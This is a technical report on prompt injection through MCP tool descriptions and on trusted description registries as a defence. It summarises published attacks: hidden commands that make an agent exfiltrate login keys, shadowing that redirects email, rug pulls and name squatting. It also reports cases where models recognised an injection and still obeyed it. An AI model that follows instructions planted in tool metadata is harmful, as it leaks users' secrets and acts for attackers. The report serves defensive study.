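# Trusted Registries for Tool Descriptions: Protecting LLM Agents from Instructions Hidden in Tool Metadata

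## What is a tool description, and who normally writes it?

A large language model (LLM) can only produce text on its own, so it needs other software to do things like look up a train time or send an email. Developers call each such action a tool. An LLM agent is a program that lets a model use tools, often many in a row, to finish a task. The model finds out what a tool is for by reading its tool description, a short passage in ordinary language. Whoever built the tool normally writes this description.

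Having a tool's developer write its description is convenient because the developer knows the tool best, but it also lets outsiders give the model any text they choose. A description registry is a service, separate from the tool's provider, that stores approved descriptions and supplies them to agents in place of the provider's text.

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool into executable code, which performs the task and is never given to the model, and a description, which the application loads into the model's context. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next words.

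### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Ye and colleagues describe MCP servers as a primary way to distribute third-party tools.

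The official architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes a host, a client and a server. The host is the application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, that runs the model, connects to tools and decides what text enters the context. The server is the program that carries out tool calls. The client is a connector inside the host, which creates one for each server, so in practice the people who build hosts are responsible for meeting the protocol's requirements for clients.

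A server can run on the user's own machine, such as one that reads local files, or on its provider's computers, such as the one run by the error-monitoring company Sentry. The user can at least try to inspect a local server's code, but a remote server's code stays with the company that runs it.

The publisher writes and distributes a tool server, and the operator deploys an agent and decides which tools it may use. On a personal laptop, the operator is often the user.

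Under the principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* page, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This separation limits what servers can read, but does much less to limit what they can write. The host combines the tool definitions from all its servers, and the model reads them together.

### What a tool definition contains

The full record of a tool is its tool definition. Here is one for an invented and harmless weather tool:

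```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Returns a seven-day forecast for one city. Use it for questions about upcoming weather.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and country, e.g. Oslo, Norway"
      }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": true
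  }
}
```

| Field | What it holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | A short identifier | The host uses it to call the tool |
| `description` | Free text about the tool | The model uses it to choose among tools |
| `inputSchema` | The arguments, their types and a note on each | The model fills in the arguments; software can check their types |
| `annotations` | Hints about the tool's behaviour | The host can use them to decide whether to ask the user first |

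The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* also allows a display title, icons and an output schema. The publisher writes both the main description and the note on `city` as free text, and in this report "tool description" covers both.

The annotations include four yes-or-no hints about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes could destroy something, whether the host can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a publisher leaves them out, worst-case defaults apply. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post on annotations, a tool without any counts as one that may make destructive changes and reach beyond a closed domain.

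The description has no such default and is optional. The November 2025 version of the schema, reproduced on the documentation site Docs.rs, requires only a name and an input schema for each tool. A comment in the schema likens the description to a "hint" for the model. Without descriptions, though, a model with forty tools would have to guess what each one does from its name.

### One tool call from start to finish

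Suppose a user asks an agent whether it will rain in Oslo on Friday. In the simplest arrangement, the host has already sent a `tools/list` request to every connected server, and each server has replied with a list of tool definitions like the one above. No third party is involved, and the host receives the text as the server sent it.

The host then merges the lists and places the definitions in the model's context. Anthropic's software, for example, assembles a single system prompt, the block of standing instructions that comes before a conversation. According to *Define tools*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude, this prompt contains a sentence about the available tools, formatting instructions, the tool definitions, and the developer's own system prompt, in that order. A third party's description of a weather tool therefore appears in the same block as the developer's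 instructions, and before them.

Hosts with hundreds of tools often avoid loading every definition into the model's context. The host still fetches all the definitions, but it gives the model a search tool and loads the full text only for promising candidates. The Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* compares the two methods: loading everything at once takes about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), while loading only what the task needs takes about 2,000. The guide suggests switching to search once definitions fill a set share of the context window, for example 1 to 5%. The publisher's wording still matters because many such searches match the query against the descriptions, so it can determine whether a tool reaches the model at all.

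Using the definition, the model picks `get_forecast` and writes a structured request with the tool's name and one argument, "Oslo, Norway". The host reads the request, may ask the user to confirm it, and sends a `tools/call` message to the right server. The server, not the model, runs the code and returns a result, in the simplest case a line of text. The host adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool. A server can therefore put text into the context through its results as well as its tool descriptions.

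The description is not part of the tool call. The message to the server contains the tool's name, the arguments and some protocol data, but no record of which description the model read. A host could therefore show the model a different description and the server would still work. MCP does not rule this out, because it specifies how programs exchange context and leaves applications to manage what they receive.

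A server may also add, remove or change tools at any time, and it can notify hosts that have subscribed to such changes. A host that receives a notice typically fetches the new list and updates the list given to the model, even in the middle of a conversation.

### Why the model cannot check what it reads

The model cannot check a description against the tool's implementation. As Ye and colleagues point out, it cannot see the implementation and relies entirely on descriptions to select a tool. If `get_forecast` also recorded every city the user asked about, the model would see the same definition and the same forecast. Ye and colleagues think even human experts would find the comparison hard unless they read the code carefully.

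A second difficulty is that honest descriptions contain a good deal of advice. In its guide, Anthropic asks developers to describe what a tool does, when the model should use it and how it behaves, and telling a model when to use a tool is close to giving it an instruction. Similarly, if a server keeps a shopping basket for a limited time, MCP's page on tools recommends stating the limit in the description so that the model can take it into account. A filter that removed everything resembling guidance would therefore damage good tools.

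The third difficulty is that language models do not separate commands from data, as designers can in older software. Databases once suffered badly from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a search box, for example, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark the user's input as data so that the database engine never treats it as a command. Language models have no equivalent because, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a model does not distinguish "data" from "instructions" internally and simply predicts the next token from all the text so far.

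Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker gets text into a model's context, and the model acts on it as though it came from someone with the authority to give it instructions. *Artificial intelligence prompt injection*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types into the chat, from indirect injection, in which the model reads the attacker's text in a web page or document. The NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate such attacks.

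Description injection is prompt injection through a tool definition. Researchers mostly call it tool poisoning, and it ranges from hidden commands to simple praise for the attacker's own tool. It can reach the model more often than a malicious web page can. An agent reads the page only if a task leads there, but a host that loads all its tool definitions at the start shows the model the poisoned text in every conversation, even if the model never calls that tool.

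### What the MCP specification requires, and what it leaves to the host

The specification of 28 July 2026 requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Its page on tools has no such rule for the description field.

The Model Context Protocol's overview page, drafted for the same release, goes a little further. It advises caution about "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" from untrusted servers, a phrase broad enough to include the description field. But the advice uses a lower-case "should", and by the document's own convention such words carry their formal meaning only in capitals. The July release did not revisit the matter. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers everything since November 2025, has no entry on trust in annotations or descriptions.

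The annotation rule was a compromise. When contributors first discussed annotations, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. In the end, the specification called every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the blog post that recounts this history, a server can still claim to be read-only and delete the user's files.

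Neither document gives criteria for calling a server "trusted". According to the same post, most clients trust every installed server equally. This makes the rule much weaker, because in those clients a user who installs a malicious server also marks it as trusted.

Even a strict host could not simply extend the rule to descriptions. A host that distrusts an annotation can fall back on the cautious default and ask the user before each call, but withholding a distrusted description leaves the model with little basis for choosing a tool. The host would need other text to replace the description, and MCP does not provide any.

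Most of the remaining protection depends on the host. The *Architecture* page makes it responsible for security policy, user consent and combining context from different clients, and the overview says that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. The page on tools recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the host show the arguments before sending them and log what tools do. These precautions are sensible, but they take effect after the model has read the description and made its choice. MCP's separate guide for implementers, *Security best practices*, covers at length stolen access tokens, forged web requests and malicious programs on the user's machine, but has no section on misleading tool descriptions.

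### Hashes and signatures

A host that gets a tool description from somewhere other than the server must verify that the text is the approved version and confirm who approved it. Two standard cryptographic techniques help with this.

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from any piece of data. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different hash. With a sound formula, nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash. A host that has stored the hash of an approved description can therefore detect any later change, although the hash does not reveal who wrote the text.

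A digital signature identifies the publisher of a tool description. The publisher computes it from the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. The check depends on the publisher keeping the key secret and on the host having the right public key. It doesn't establish that the description is true, because a publisher can also sign a false one.

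## What can an attacker do through a description, and how often does it work?

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025), a warning that the agent-security company Invariant Labs issued on 1 April. Its researchers had found that a publisher could hide instructions in a tool description to steal data or trigger actions the user never asked for. They counted Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among those at risk. Ten days later, in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the company announced a scanner for tool poisoning and a related trick, the "rug pull". According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), a paper on defences for single agents, Invariant Labs used "tool poisoning" to cover hidden instructions, rug pulls and shadowing.

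Later papers divide the subject much more finely. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to MCP systems, six of which work through a tool's name or text. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) sorts attacks into 25 classes. Five mechanisms are enough for judging a description registry, because they differ in which text somebody would have to control.

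| Attack | What the attacker does | Must the model call the attacker's tool? | Where the text sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit poisoning | Writes a command to the model into the definition | Often, but not always | Description, parameter notes, sometimes annotations |
| Implicit poisoning | Makes false or flattering claims about the tool | Yes | Description |
| Shadowing | Writes text that changes how the model uses somebody else's tool | No | Description |
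| Rug pull | Changes the tool or its definition after approval | Depends on the new text | Any field, or the code |
| Squatting | Copies or imitates a trusted tool's name | Yes | Name |

All five depend on somebody connecting the host to the attacker's server, usually after finding it in a public registry that does little vetting.

### Explicit poisoning

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, demonstrated explicit poisoning with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool takes a free-text note as a third argument, and its description contains an instruction to fill the note with a file of login keys. When a user asks for the sum of 21 and 21, the model first reads the keys with the host's own file-reading tool. It then calls the addition tool with the two numbers and the keys. This call sends the keys to the attacker's server, but the user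 still gets the correct sum.

Li and Gao tested this on Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4, and on three coding assistants, Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, each paired in turn with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran every test five times. When the poisoned text targeted the host's built-in tools, the attack succeeded in every run with Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-4o, it succeeded in four of five runs on Cursor, two on Cline and one on Windsurf. The displayed reasoning showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could recognise the instructions as abnormal but still followed them.

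Confirmation dialogs offer only limited protection. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that Claude Desktop shows every argument before a call, but the user has to scroll sideways to read a long one. Stolen text can therefore be out of view. People who approve many calls a day also stop reading the dialogs.

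A poisoned description can work even if the model never calls the tool it belongs to. In one of the most effective designs that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, the description contains an instruction to send a file through a different, legitimate tool before answering the user, with regulatory compliance as the stated reason. Attackers can also put commands in the notes on individual parameters. Shen and colleagues treat these notes as a separate target because the model reads them when it fills in the arguments.

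### Implicit poisoning: Context7 and Exa

In implicit poisoning, the description contains no visible command. The attacker makes the tool sound better, safer or more relevant than it is so that the model chooses it over competing tools. The attacker gains only when the model calls the tool, for example because the tool charges for each use or collects the data users send it.

Ye and colleagues give a real example from two servers that look up current programming documentation, Context7 and Exa. Exa's description contained rules that strongly encouraged models to use its tool for any task involving code, and phrases such as "highest quality" and "freshest context". As a result, a model may call Exa's tool even when the user asks for Context7 by name.

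Nothing in this example suggests malice. Exa's wording is ordinary marketing copy, and honest descriptions also contain advice on when to use a tool. But a user who asks for one company's service and gets another's has still lost control of the choice. The case is also close to explicit poisoning, because advice on when to use a tool is close to an instruction.

Attackers don't have to write persuasive descriptions by hand. Ye and colleagues describe ToolHijacker, an attack that automatically optimises a tool's description to suit a model's preferences. Such text also gets past scanners that look for suspicious commands, because it contains none.

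### Shadowing: the email that went to somebody else

Because the model reads all the servers' definitions together, text in one tool's description can affect how the model uses another tool. In Li and Gao's shadowing experiment, the attacker again supplied an addition tool. This time the attacker wrote in its description, falsely, that the real recipient for a separate email tool was always the attacker's address. When the user asked the agent to send an email, the model filled in that address, and the host sent the message without the agent ever calling the addition tool.

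The attack worked in most pairings of Cursor, Windsurf and Cline with the same three models, though there was one failure case for GPT-4o on Windsurf. Only Claude Desktop checked the arguments, and it did so unreliably, sometimes blocking the call and sometimes displaying a refusal but making the call anyway. Li and Gao present these five-run tests as proof that the attack is feasible, not as an estimate of its success rate.

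Shadowing is hard to notice afterwards. By default, every host in the experiment except Cline showed only a short summary of each call, so the user would see a confirmation that the email was sent. A log of tool calls would show a normal call to a trusted email tool, with no record of the server whose description caused the problem. Reviewers therefore have to check each tool's description for statements about other tools, even if nobody uses the tool.

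### Rug pulls

A rug pull is a change to a tool or its definition after a user has approved it. The publisher releases a harmless tool, waits for people to install it, and then replaces the description, the code or both. Shen and colleagues credit Invariant Labs with identifying this attack too.

Updates can make it very easy for an attacker to change a tool's description. Many users start a local server with `npx`, a command that downloads and runs a software package. Li and Gao note that with the `latest` tag, `npx` fetches the newest version at every start, so new text can arrive without anyone deciding to accept it. Changing the text is even easier on a remote server, because the publisher can edit it at any time without sending the user anything. An outsider who takes over an honest publisher's account can make the same changes.

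Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of eleven frameworks for building agents and found that none compared a tool's description with the version received earlier. They reported the problem to the maintainers of the MCP software kit, who rejected the report and replied that hosts should protect against rug pulls by having tool calls reviewed. Review is a weak protection if the new text works by shadowing, because the call under review belongs to a trusted tool. With pinning, a host stores a hash of the approved definition and can refuse any definition that differs.

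If nobody compares versions, a rug pull always succeeds in replacing the description. The damage then depends on whether the new text uses explicit poisoning, implicit poisoning or shadowing, so a success rate for rug pulls alone would not mean much.

### Squatting on a trusted name

Squatting works through the `name` field or the server's name. The attacker may rely on a person's mistake, for instance by listing a server as "github-mcp" and waiting for someone who wants "github". Shen and colleagues give the example of two Google Drive connectors whose names differ only in hyphens and underscores.

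The host can also cause the wrong tool to run. Li and Gao connected Cursor to two servers that each had a tool called `send_email`. Cursor added the server's name to each tool in the list it showed the model, so the model could tell them apart. But Cursor ignored the server's name when it made the call and always ran the first `send_email` in its list, even when the model had picked the other one. Better descriptions would not have helped, because the model had chosen correctly.

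Rejecting duplicate tool names can prevent some of these attacks without any inspection of the descriptions. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked all 14 of their test scenarios in which the malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name. This rule does not block names that are only similar.

This report uses "shadowing" as Li and Gao do, to mean text that changes how a model uses another tool. Shen and colleagues use the word for collisions between tool names, including those across servers.

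### How often models fall for it

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the largest recent measurement between 22 and 24 July and presented it at a security workshop in November 2026. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 test configurations, for a total of 9,720 combinations. The configurations were the eleven frameworks and, as a baseline, a direct connection to OpenAI's programming interface.

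In each test, a legitimate server offered five tools for handling files and web requests, and a malicious server supplied the poisoned definitions. The researchers planted a secret in a shared folder, gave the agent a harmless task, and set up a web server to record anything sent to the attacker. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued a tool call that served the attacker's goal, such as one containing the attacker's address or the planted secret, or if the recording server received a request.

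By that measure, 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict were successful attacks, an attack success rate of 22.9%. In 255 of them, or 2.8% of all scored combinations, the secret demonstrably reached the recording server. The gap partly reflects how the test worked, because in about half of the successes the agent sent the attacker's address to a dummy tool on the malicious server, and the dummy could not pass anything on.

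The 22.9% also includes attacks that enter the context by other routes, such as poisoned tool results and conversation memory. Direct poisoning of tool descriptions, the class closest to this report's subject, succeeded 27.2% of the time over 26 scenarios. Text in annotations succeeded 24.3% of the time, so attackers could still use annotations if a registry replaced only the descriptions. A single shadowing scenario succeeded in 13.9% of cases. Descriptions that gave the command in Chinese or German and presented it as a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time. Commands in invisible characters never worked.

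The average conceals very large differences between models:

| Attack success rate | Models |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Claude Fable 5 (0.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 (1.5%), Claude Sonnet 5 (1.9%), DeepSeek-R1 (3.6%), Gemma 3 27B (4.1%) |
| 12 to 15% | GPT-5.5 (12.4%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%) |
| 21 to 30% | Mistral Large 2 (21.6%), GLM-5 (24.3%), Llama 4 Scout (28.1%), Qwen3-Next-80B (29.8%) |
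| 34 to 50% | Ministral 3 14B (34.3%), GPT-OSS-120B (38.1%), Mistral Large 3 (43.7%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (44.0%), Llama 4 Maverick (44.1%), Amazon Nova Pro (49.7%) |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway. The list of tested models was fairly current in July, but it does not cover the strongest models now on sale because it leaves out Claude Fable 5.2 and all GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

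I would not read every low score as caution, though.

 

Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed the same tasks without an attack, so a model that uses tools badly can look resistant. Their scenarios also come from published techniques, which the developers of newer models may have trained against. Even a rate of 0.4% matters, because a host may load the text into every conversation and an attacker can keep whichever wording works.

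The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the other three differed for accidental reasons. Pydantic AI's rate fell to 16.6% because of its rule on duplicate names. AG2 scored 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the model had requested. smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, scored 34.4%. None of the 12 had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions, so the experiment did not measure how often attacks succeed against one. The closest evidence is from a simple pattern scanner that the researchers wrote, which would have rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios before a model read them.

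### What happens when the attacker tunes the text

An attacker can revise a description until it works. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. One model rewrites the poisoned description, a second judges whether it looks malicious, and a third stands in for the targeted agent. The program keeps the best version and repeats the cycle up to three times by default.

Li and colleagues call their attack "implicit" because the agent never calls the poisoned tool. However, the poisoned tool's description still contains a command to call a powerful, legitimate tool before doing what the user asked. A request to read a file could end with the agent overwriting the user's login keys. In this report's terms, the attack is explicit poisoning combined with shadowing.

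Success rates across the 12 settings ranged from 7.4% to 84.2%. The highest was on GPT-3.5-turbo, where handwritten descriptions had achieved 48.2%. The other models were o1-mini, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three sizes of Qwen3, each tested by Li and colleagues with reasoning mode on and off. All are well behind today's models, and each setting had only one run, so the 84.2% is weak evidence about current agents. The improvement over handwritten text is more informative, because it exceeded ten percentage points in eight of the 12 settings. The low rates for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 might not hold against an attacker who tuned the text for those models.

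Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate from 7.4% to 40.5% for the smallest version of Qwen3 and from 28.8% to 69.9% for the middle one. Li and colleagues found that more capable models ignored the poisoned text less often, and they take this as a sign that such models can be easier to manipulate. Shaikh and Montaruli, however, found that Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2. Resistance seems to depend on what a developer trains for, not simply on how capable the model is.

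### Seven hosts against four attacks

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested four kinds of poisoned description on seven finished applications: Claude Desktop, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Langflow. They tried to make the agent read sensitive files, log the user's activity, create a phishing link, or download and run a remote script. Most of the applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used Claude Opus 4, Cursor used its default selection of models, and Cline also used Grok Code Fast 1.

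Of the 28 combinations, Huang and colleagues rated 16 safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. Cursor was unsafe against all four attacks. In the file-reading test, the user asked for a sum and Cursor passed on the contents of two sensitive files without a warning. The fifth unsafe result was Cline's, for running a remote script. Both Cursor and Cline ran the script when "explicitly instructed", so the description may not have been the only cause.

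Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, which is nearly the opposite of what Shaikh and Montaruli found for frameworks. This is partly because finished hosts include features that frameworks lack, such as warnings and link previews. Gemini CLI and Claude Code, for example, passed the phishing test because they run in a text terminal, where the agent could not produce a disguised link. But the comparison does not fully separate the host's effect from the model's. Cursor, the host with the worst results, did not run on the same fixed model as most of the others, and several of the safe ratings were due only to Claude Sonnet 4.5 refusing the instruction.

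### Why the percentages do not line up

It is tempting to put 84.2%, 27.2% and 22.9% in a row and look for a trend. The numbers measure different things.

Studies differ most in how they define success. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent chose the tool the attacker wanted. Shaikh and Montaruli required the agent to issue a harmful call or contact the attacker's server, so a call the model wrote but the framework never sent did not count.

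Papers also differ in whether they report a maximum or an average. The 84.2% is a maximum over 12 settings, though Shaikh and Montaruli cite it as the method's success rate. Their own 22.9% is an average over 18 models. For comparisons with the maximum of 72.8% from MCPTox, an earlier benchmark of tool poisoning, they suggest using the rate for their most vulnerable model, 49.7%.

How a study handles failed runs can also change its result. Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4% excludes runs that ended in an error, many of which were refusals by the provider's content filter. Counting all of those runs as successful attacks would be an odd choice, but it would raise the rate to 13.5%.

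Even studies that use the same name don't always mean the same thing by it. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of 25 attacks on nine models, uses "tool poisoning" for fabricated validation results that get past a security check. Published counts of the malicious cases in MCPTox also differ. Huang and colleagues give 1,312, *Weighing the Envelope* gives 1,348, and Li and colleagues give 1,497. These may be counts of different versions of the benchmark, but a reader who sees only the name cannot tell which version a study used.

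Figures for defences have the same weakness. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own filter, which could allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. On the same data, the filter's false-alarm rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as alarms and 1.51% if only blocks did.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. They support the conclusions that attack success rates differ greatly between models, that tuned text works better than handwritten text, and that the frameworks tested pass descriptions along without checking them.

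### Who writes the text

Few of the companies and projects involved consider themselves responsible for checking the text. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of LangChain, the most widely used framework in the test, replied that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework already describes MCP servers as trusted. The makers of Haystack similarly expect users to vet servers themselves, although they agreed to explain the risk more clearly.

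That leaves the model as the main safeguard. Training can teach it to refuse a command to steal a file, but a flattering description contains no command to refuse, and the model has nothing to check a false description against. In all five attacks, the party that writes the text also benefits from it.

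## How does a registry replace the server's own description?

With a description registry, someone other than the tool's provider writes the description, because the provider wants its tool to be chosen. The server still supplies a capability declaration, which contains what software needs to call the tool: its identifier, the types of its arguments and the permissions it requires. The registry supplies all the text in ordinary language.

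### From declaration to call

The design has five steps:

1. The publisher submits a tool to the registry together with its capability declaration.
2. An auditor examines the tool and writes a description, or approves one that the publisher has proposed.
3. The registry stores the text under a key made of the server's identity, the tool's identifier, the version and a hash of the input schema.
4. A host that connects to the server receives the declaration, works out the same key and fetches the matching text. It discards any prose the server has sent.
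5. The model reads the registry's text and picks a tool. The host sends the call straight to the server, as it would without a registry.

Each part of the key prevents a mix-up. The server's identity distinguishes two servers that both offer `send_email`, and the version distinguishes two releases whose code differs behind the same arguments. The schema hash changes if the publisher adds an argument, so a description written for a tool with two arguments cannot be applied to a tool with three. All this depends on the host knowing which server and version it is talking to, which requires signatures and pinning.

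The design requires little change to MCP, because tool calls do not include the description. An existing server can keep sending its own description, which the host discards. However, an MCP tool definition has no field for permissions, and annotations are only hints, so the registry would have to add such a field or let the auditor record the permissions.

The host can replace the server's description itself, or a proxy can do it. A proxy is a program that forwards messages between the host and the servers. It works even with an unmodified host, because the host receives only the tool list that the proxy sends.

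The host also needs a firm rule for tools that have no record. If it falls back on the server's own text, an attacker can bypass the registry by leaving a tool unregistered. One such tool can undo the protection for all the others through shadowing. The safe rule is to hide unregistered tools from the model, although this also hides legitimate new ones.

### The same upload tool in both designs

Ye and colleagues illustrate explicit poisoning with a tool called `upload_file`, which takes a file path and a note, stores the file online and returns a download link. Here is a harmless version, with some invented advertising of the kind that honest publishers write. In the ordinary design, the model reads all of it:

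```json
{
  "name": "upload_file",
  "description": "The fastest, most trusted way to share files. Uploads a file with a note to free cloud storage and returns the download link. Use it whenever the user mentions a file.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "file_path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The file to upload"
      },
      "note": {
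        "type": "string",
        "description": "Tell us about the file. More detail is better!"
      }
    },
    "required": ["file_path", "note"]
  }
}
```

In the registry design, the server only has to send a declaration, here with an invented field for permissions:

```json
{
  "name": "upload_file",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "file_path": { "type": "string" },
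      "note": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["file_path", "note"]
  },
  "permissions": ["read-local-file", "send-to:files.example"]
}
```

The host fetches the approved text, combines it with the argument types and gives the model this:

```json
{
  "name": "upload_file",
  "description": "Uploads one local file and a short note to files.example and returns a download link. Anyone with the link can open the file.",
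  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "file_path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Path of the file to upload"
      },
      "note": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Short label shown beside the link"
      }
    },
    "required": ["file_path", "note"]
  }
}
```

The description the model now receives omits the instruction to use the tool whenever the user mentions a file and the claim that a longer note is better. It adds that anyone with the link can open the file, which the publisher had left out. The host does not pass the permissions to the model, but can use them to decide when to ask the user first.

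If the user asks for a link to a report, the host sends the same message with or without a registry, containing the name `upload_file`, the path and a note. In Ye and colleagues' poisoned version, the description also contains an instruction to read the user's private key and pass it as the note. An ordinary host forwards that instruction to the model with the rest of the description, while a host with a registry deletes it first.

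### The protection as an argument

The claim that this design protects the model rests on three premises:

1. Before the first tool call, the model's context contains no prose written by a tool server.
2. The registry's text is benign, meaning that it is true and contains no instruction that works against the user.
3. The text belongs to the tool that the host will actually call.

Therefore, a server cannot inject anything through tool descriptions before the first call.

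The conclusion follows because description injection works through the text that describes a tool. Under these premises, all of that text comes from the registry, is harmless and describes the right tool. If any premise fails, an attack becomes possible again. A server could hide a command in a field that the host failed to strip, or trick the auditor into approving the command. It could also attach the registry's accurate description of a tool that reads files to a tool that deletes them.

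The second premise is hard to meet because a description has to be harmless alongside every other tool the host loads. An auditor who reads each description alone could miss a remark about "the email tool". But banning all mention of other tools would be too strict. Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern scanner flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, and six of those nine merely named another tool from the same server, as in "Use read_text_file instead". A sensible rule would allow references within one server and forbid them across servers.

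Even if all three premises hold, the argument does not cover the tool's code. An upload tool with an accurate description could still send a second copy of the file to someone else. The argument also holds only until the first call, because the server's reply then enters the context.

The protection is still worth having because the attacker has to wait until the model calls the tool, and the model selects tools using text the attacker did not write.

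### What the server still writes

A host can enforce only the first of the three premises by itself, and doing so takes more than discarding the description field. According to *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), a model needs at least tool names, descriptions and input schemas to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. The names and schemas have to match the server's code, so they originally come from the server. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) adds the prompt templates and documents that a server can offer. A host can leave those out of the context until the user asks for them.

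| Server-written text | When it arrives | How a design can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and parameter names | Before a call | The registry assigns its own names and the host translates them |
| Enumerated values | Before a call | The auditor approves the list and the schema hash fixes it |
| Titles, defaults, examples and comments in the schema | Before a call | The host keeps only what defines argument types |
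| Annotations | Before a call | The registry supplies its own values |
| Server-wide instructions | Before a call | The host drops them or uses an approved version |
| Error messages | After a call | The host passes on a code and the registry's explanation |
| Requests for more input | After a call | The host shows them to the user as the server's words |
| Results | After a call | The host checks them against an output schema |

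#### Names

MCP recommends that tool names have at most 128 characters and contain only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Such checks stop crude attacks. In one of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios, a tool name contained a line break and a hidden comment. Amazon's Bedrock service, which they used to access the models, rejected the name in seven frameworks, and AG2's own check also rejected it.

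But a name like `use_this_first_for_every_file` satisfies the rule and still works as an instruction. The registry can instead assign a plain alias, which the host translates back to the original name when it calls the tool. The same method works for parameter names and enumerated values, although the host then has to translate the arguments too.

#### Parameters

A parameter can draw out information even if it has an ordinary name and no description. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of production programming interfaces used as agent tools, gave models a schema with twenty parameters. Some models filled in fields whose values they had no access to, such as the marker for a position in a list of results. One model put an asterisk in every visible field. A publisher who adds an optional field called `conversation_summary` may therefore receive conversation summaries without asking for them in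 prose.

A registry can leave unnecessary optional parameters out of the schema that the model sees, since a model is unlikely to fill in a field it has never heard of. Required parameters have to stay, but the host can limit what goes into them. *Causality Laundering* (2026) derives such limits automatically from the schema:

- Parameters with names like `note`, `comment` or `metadata` may hold at most 100 characters, and a filter checks them for credentials.
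- Optional text parameters may hold at most 50 characters.
- Parameters named `path`, `file` or `directory` may not point to sensitive locations.

For `upload_file`, the first rule would stop the model from pasting a private key into the note, because such keys are longer than 100 characters. A short password might still get through if the filter did not recognise it. The rules also rely partly on names the publisher chose, so they work better if the auditor has labelled each parameter by its purpose.

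#### Notes and other text in the schema

A tool's schema could contain instructions in its parameter descriptions, titles, default values, examples or comments. A host can delete every field except the ones that define types and limits.

Deleting the parameter descriptions without replacing them would make tools harder to use. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found operational constraints in 77.21% of the parameter descriptions, while 65.19% of the main tool descriptions covered only the tool's basic function. Much of what a model needs to call a tool correctly is therefore in the parameter descriptions, so the auditor has to rewrite them along with the main description.

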